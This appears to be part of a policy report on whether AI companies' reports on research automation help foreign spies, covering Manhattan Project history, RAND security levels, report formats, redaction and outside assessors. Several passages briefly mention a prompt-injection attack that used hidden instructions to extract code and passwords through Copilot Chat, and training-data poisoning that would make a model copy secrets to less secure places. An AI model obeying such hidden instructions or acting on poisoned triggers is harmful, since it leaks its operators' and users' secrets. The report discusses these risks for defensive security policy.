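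Espionage helped the Soviet Union much less with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs passed on early American ideas, but they did not lead to a working weapon. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes research by the Soviet weapons scientist German Goncharov, which showed that his colleagues worked on one of these designs without success until early 1954. Fuchs even mentioned radiation implosion, which later proved essential, but the Soviet scientists did not understand its significance in the late 1940s. An official statement of which approach had worked would have saved them years. Nobody could have written one while Fuchs was at Los Alamos, though, because the Americans didn't find a workable approach until 1951.

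### How the proposed AI reports differ

Groves published one account, after the project had succeeded and Hiroshima had revealed the most important fact, that an atomic bomb worked. AI companies would instead file reports every few months on research that was still going on. A committee under Tolman later drew up rules for declassifying atomic research, and by the end of 1946 reviewers had released about 500 documents, according to OSTI. But the reviewers selected technical papers one by one, whereas AI companies would report a set of figures every quarter.

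The content differs even more. The Smyth report described methods and plants, so it is better evidence about the danger of describing a technique, even in outline, than about the danger of reporting figures on the pace of AI development, such as the share of a company's research that AI systems do.

The later arms race offers more evidence about how information about a rival affects the pace of a race. In the late 1940s American officials knew very little about Soviet progress, and their estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied widely. The 1949 test came much earlier than they had expected. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb then argued that the Soviet Union might be ahead in developing one, and in January 1950 Truman decided to pursue it. Better information might have weakened their argument. But Holloway finds that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954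 made the Soviet effort more urgent, so news of a rival's progress could also speed up the race.

A country that learned in 1945 how to build a reactor still had to find uranium, make very pure graphite and build factories. An AI developer that learns of a better training method can try it on the chips it already has, perhaps within weeks, though a shortage of computing power may limit how far it can take the idea.

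## What would change the answer: tighter security or a different kind of report?

The Manhattan Project lost the design of its bomb to spies, even with the protection of the US Army and the Espionage Act. AI companies have begun to guard their research more closely. If they succeed, a foreign intelligence service will know less to start with and so have more to gain from a report. Lawmakers can offset this by choosing how precise a report is, how soon it comes out and who reads it.

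### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for algorithmic insights, one for each of their grades of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and builds on RAND's earlier levels for protecting model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Software that detects intruders; private test copies of internal AI systems | Very small |
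| 2 | A skilled professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a hostile insider | Formal compartments with codewords; no personal devices; monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and state resources | Offline networks; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; rules on foreign travel | Likely to change how the company operates |
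| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, $1 billion and state resources | Government-style vetting; no remote work; living quarters on site | Severe |

Many foreign intelligence agencies are in the fourth grade of attacker, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states are in the fifth. A company could therefore reach level 3, which RAND compares to existing practice in defence contracting, and still be an easy target for a foreign state. The cheaper measures probably do more to stop criminals and rivals than to stop state spies, who are the main concern here.

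At level 4, researchers would have to report certain personal relationships, clear their publications with the company and be screened when leaving a secure workspace. Level 5 would also bar anyone who worked in one of the most secret compartments from working in another. That is a particular problem in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from several areas. Some of the facilities would take years to build and might need government help.

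RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the expensive measures. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most with an intelligence background considered them essential. Neither side disputed that these measures would be costly, so the disagreement was mainly about whether the secrets justified the expense.

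### What the companies have changed since 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security, and that the effort had sped up after DeepSeek released R1 that January. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", in which only staff admitted to a project may discuss it. City AM adds that this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The company also installed fingerprint scanners and developed sensitive projects on offline systems. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* reports that other computers could reach the internet only through connections the company had approved. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) also mentions stricter vetting of staff. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific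 breach.

Some of these measures come from RAND's levels 3 and 4, but a company with fingerprint scanners can still have gaps at level 2. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described such a gap in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights.

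Outsiders have also got into AI companies' systems. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have reached Anthropic's Slack channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic confirmed only that the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

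One source told Reuters that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. That is a large commitment for a company in a close race, and its defences may now be much better than the break-ins suggest. An early-2026 estimate of baseline leakage could therefore already be too high, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

Tighter rules can also cut off outsiders who want to check on safety. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an investigation into leaks about the design of its models. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. One of them said former colleagues were now afraid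 to talk to third parties (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). If such informal contact stops, foreign spies will overhear less, but independent researchers will also learn less, and both will depend more on formal reports.

### Why a report matters more at a secure company

Suppose a report has a 5% chance of exposing a secret in a given quarter, independently of any other leak. The table shows how much the report adds to the risk of exposure at three companies with different security.

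| Chance of a leak without the report | Chance with the report | Added by the report | Report's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 3 points | 7% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 4.5 points | 31% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 4.9 points | 71% |

The total risk to the secret is more than four-fifths lower at the third company, but the report accounts for most of what remains. That company could truthfully tell a legislature that reporting had become its biggest security problem, even though the risk added by the report has grown only from 3 points to 4.9. Lawmakers should therefore look at how many points the report adds rather than its share of the total.

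These numbers also mean the companies with the best security have the best case for a more protective form of report. A company that lets every engineer read most of its code has a weaker case, at least for facts its engineers could find in it.

Better security may also reduce the 5%, because a thief could steal the company's own draft of the report, but it would not protect copies held elsewhere. Strict compartments create another difficulty, because somebody has to collect information from all of them to calculate a company-wide figure. A thief could learn something from the resulting document that no single compartment would reveal. Executives presumably need such totals anyway, so the document might exist even without a report.

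### What automation could do to leaks

As AI systems take over more research, a company may need fewer people to know each secret. There is little direct evidence on this, so the argument is mostly reasoning. Suppose 50 people know a training method and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people need to know the method, the chance falls to about 10%.

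But the agents leave written records of what they try. OpenAI said in 2026 that it monitored every use of its Astra model as an agent for risky actions, including during training, according to an article carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. This monitoring is good safety practice, but any records the company keeps may describe experiments that a person would once have remembered or written on a whiteboard. A thief who gained access to those records could learn about many projects at once.

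Internal AI tools can also expose secrets to the wrong people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal restricted work to unauthorized users. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a related weakness in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let an attacker use hidden instructions to extract code and passwords from private repositories. Security staff at AI companies also worry that someone could poison a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

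A criminal case from October 2026 shows how an insider might use such a tool. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has not been convicted, and the alleged searches were about travel, not research. But an engineer with broad access could ask the same kind of tool how the company divides its computing power.

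If an AI assistant can add up the work of many teams in a few minutes, an informant may no longer have to be a senior manager to know how fast a company is progressing. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may also have put off some attackers, but AI agents can now search it. Automation may therefore reduce leaks through conversation while making a single break-in or disloyal employee more damaging. Which effect is larger probably depends on how strictly companies limit what their own AI tools can access.

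### Separating the public report from the restricted one

Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures about internal models into four categories:

- **Capabilities** include benchmark scores and whether an internal model is a variant of a public one.
- **Usage** covers the tasks a company gives its models, and how much of their work on its training systems a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations** include the company's monitoring systems and whether it has tested if a model can fool them.
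- **Governance** covers forbidden uses, responses to worrying behaviour, and roughly how many staff can use the models and how senior they are.

For capabilities, companies would publish benchmark scores and a simplified figure for how they divide their computing power, such as a proportion instead of the number of hours their chips ran. If a company couldn't simplify a figure safely, or if publishing it might make rivals speed up, it would give the figure to regulators or to outside experts bound by a confidentiality agreement. Auditors would learn immediately how an internal model was related to the company's other models, and the public would after a short delay.

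The public version would describe how the company uses models only in general terms, such as that they help with coding or produce training data. Trusted outsiders would learn where in the training process the company used the models and how independently the models worked. This would keep most information about technique out of the public version.

Even the governance details, which look harmless by comparison, include how many people have access and how senior they are, which would interest anyone hoping to recruit one of them. A rough number seems enough for the public, and a regulator who wanted to know whether too many people had access could ask for more.

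### One figure reported in six ways

The forms of report are easier to compare using a single figure, such as the share of a company's research led by AI systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this share was 12% at one company in the first quarter, 22% in the second and 34% in the third. At three other companies, it was 20%, 12% and 10% in the third quarter.

| Form of the third-quarter report | What the public version contains | What it mainly hides from a spy | What it costs oversight |
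|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and immediate | 34% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Range | 25–50% | The precise level | Changes within the range |
| Delay of two quarters | 12% | The current pace | Half a year's warning |
| Industry-wide average | 19% | Which company leads | Which company to inspect |
| Redaction | A gap and a reason for it | The figure | Any public check on the figure |
| Confidential filing | Nothing | The figure, unless the spy steals it | Checks by anyone outside the chosen group |

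A range hides less than it seems to. If a foreign service had only rumours and considered every value from 10% to 60% equally likely, its typical error would be 50 ÷ √12, or about 14 points. The published range is 25 points wide, which halves that error to 25 ÷ √12, or about 7 points. When a company moves from one range to the next, readers also learn that its figure has just crossed the boundary.

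Ranges work better against an intelligence service that wants to test its informants. An informant who says 30% and another who says 45% would both match the published range, whereas the exact figure would show which was closer. But a rise from 34% to 49% in the next quarter would not appear, and legislators might miss the acceleration they most wanted to see. Narrower ranges would show the rise but also give the service more information.

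A delay suits figures on pace because they go out of date quickly. If Anthropic had published its index six months late, a reader in August 2026 would have seen February's figure of less than 1% instead of 26%, and concluded that AI led almost none of the work. This would have badly misled a member of Congress as well as a spy. An intelligence service could also still check its informants later by comparing the old figure with what they said at the time.

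How much a delay helps depends on whether the company releases the model in the meantime. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information that government AI safety institutes might give each other into three tiers. A model's test results go in the most restricted tier if they are shared before its release, and in the middle tier if they are shared afterwards. One of her concerns is that leaked results could point competitors towards research they would not otherwise have considered promising. That danger falls once anyone can try the model, but a fixed delay of six months would give no such protection if the company still hadn't released it.

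An industry-wide average hides which company leads, although a company that knows its own figure can narrow down the others'. The average still reveals much about how fast the industry is moving overall, so it wouldn't do much to prevent the reaction some people fear most, a foreign government racing to keep up. It can also hide a large change at one company from regulators. If the leading company's figure jumped from 34% to 58% and the others' didn't change, the average would rise only from 19% to 25%.

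Only the people who can act on the exact figure see it in a confidential filing, so a foreign intelligence service has to steal it. But Thurnherr points out that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Outside researchers also can't check the filing for mistakes, so its usefulness depends on how well officials review it. An understaffed agency might miss a misleading definition that academics would have caught quickly.

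For a figure like this one, the best compromise is probably to give regulators the exact number immediately and publish it after one or two quarters. The public would still get an exact record, and the people responsible for responding would not have to wait. But if research were speeding up so fast that two quarters made a decisive difference, the public would learn of it too late to influence the response. A rule could shorten the delay when the figure rises by more than a set amount, although early publication, like an extra report, would itself signal a large rise.

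### Redaction and the trade-secret exemption

Redaction lets the company decide what the public sees. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois as they stood that September. All four, including the bill that became California's SB 53, let a developer remove details from its published safety framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer had to describe and justify each redaction as far as it could without revealing the secret. The other three bills let the state's attorney general request the full text, but California's had no such provision.

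Hattingh accepts that companies have secrets worth protecting, but he objects that "trade secret" can cover almost anything a company keeps confidential that would lose commercial value if competitors knew it. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability might qualify. The 34% in the example might qualify too, since competitors could infer from it how far ahead the company was. Courts usually settle such questions only when somebody sues, so a company that wants to hide an embarrassing number has little reason not to call it a trade secret.

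He suggests that companies should not be able to use trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should have a procedure for challenging redactions. A company would submit its redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's side and considering other ways to disclose the information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and some state rules on fracking already allow similar challenges.

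These changes would not settle the argument about espionage. Hattingh would still allow redactions on grounds of national security, so a company that could no longer call its automation figure a trade secret might say instead that disclosing it would help China. An attorney general's office may be less able to judge that claim than a commercial claim. It could ask federal intelligence officials, but they might prefer secrecy whenever they were unsure.

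Legislators also have a legal reason to decide early how much companies may withhold. American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment restricts the government's power to take property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not publish data a pesticide maker had submitted under a legal promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after that promise ended. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists, although nobody had explicitly promised to keep them secret. If the first AI laws let companies withhold whatever they call a trade secret, later legislators may find it harder to demand more.

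### Letting assessors inspect the company

A government or the company itself can let outsiders inspect the company's work instead of relying on its written reports. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR access similar to an employee's, including to its offices and internal tools. It excluded some categories of information, including its models' designs, because it considered them likely to leak. This exclusion separates technique from pace roughly as supporters of reporting recommend. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research. According to METR, OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

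An assessor with this access could check how the company arrived at 34% and publish only a conclusion, such as that the figure was sound and still below some agreed level. Far less information would leave the company than in a detailed filing. But each assessor is another person a spy might approach, and an assessor who moves between companies could carry secrets from one to the next, even by accident.

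A post by a METR staff member on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes the drawbacks of limited access. During METR's joint assessment of four companies, its staff had to justify each question in advance by connecting it to the risk of misaligned AI. They couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have revealed problems that nobody had thought to ask about. For months only a small group within METR could see all the answers, and when the group was later allowed to talk to others, those people raised many considerations the group had missed. In a separate exercise at one company, a METR employee working alone spent three weeks testing security and had to avoid revealing anything, even to his manager.

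The account comes from someone whose job is to get more access, but the difficulties it describes are specific and believable. Confidentiality causes these difficulties, and a legislature would not see them in the text of a rule. An assessor can do everything the rule requires and still miss a serious problem because the right person never saw the evidence.

### Publishing nearly all research

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, would go to the other extreme. Its Plan A proposes an agreement in which the United States and China would jointly regulate advanced AI so that neither had to race the other. Under what the plan calls total research transparency, companies would make public almost everything their researchers could see, including training code, experimental results and model designs. Readers could work out from these records what share of the research AI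 systems led.

The companies would still guard model weights, even from their own researchers. One reason to treat weights differently from training methods is their size. The plan would limit the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a one-page description of a new training method, roughly 3,000 characters, would get out in a few thousandths of a second, while one terabyte of weights would take about 12 days even if nothing else used the connection. Twelve days isn't very long, so the limit could only be one layer of protection. The plan would also publish a copy of everything that left, which would make it hard to smuggle out so much data unnoticed.

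The authors' other reason is that they think it is extremely difficult to keep insights from a determined state. They guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If inspectors published redacted reports and researchers could come and go, they think 47% would still leak, mainly through the researchers. To reduce this to about 14%, companies would have to keep researchers and inspectors on site and stop them from communicating with the outside world, much as in RAND's level 5. The authors call these numbers very rough and say they are not security experts. But if the first two are even approximately right, ordinary secrecy prevents fairly little of the leakage.

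They worry more about governments regulating AI badly than about secret projects benefiting from published research, and they expect better decisions in return for the extra leakage. Independent scientists could check a company's safety claims, and competitors could point out dangerous practices as they happened. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if everyone could copy the results.

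The strongest objection to the plan is still that a government could sign the agreement, hide a data centre and use every published technique there while revealing nothing of its own. Guarding the weights would not prevent this, because a secret project with enough computing power could train its own model. The main proposed answer is to limit how many new algorithms anyone develops, so that there is less to copy, and to have inspectors from each country watch how the other uses its computing power. Both measures depend on finding the hidden chips. The leaked insights would matter much less if inspectors could reliably find them, but otherwise the plan might help the side that cheated.

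Smaller groups could benefit too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a small team could apply cheap post-training techniques to a model anyone can download, without stealing weights or building a data centre.

The METR staff member supports total transparency but concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditing instead. Without an agreement that China also kept and inspectors could enforce, an American law requiring companies to publish nearly all their research would give away the techniques themselves, which a quarterly figure on automation does not contain.
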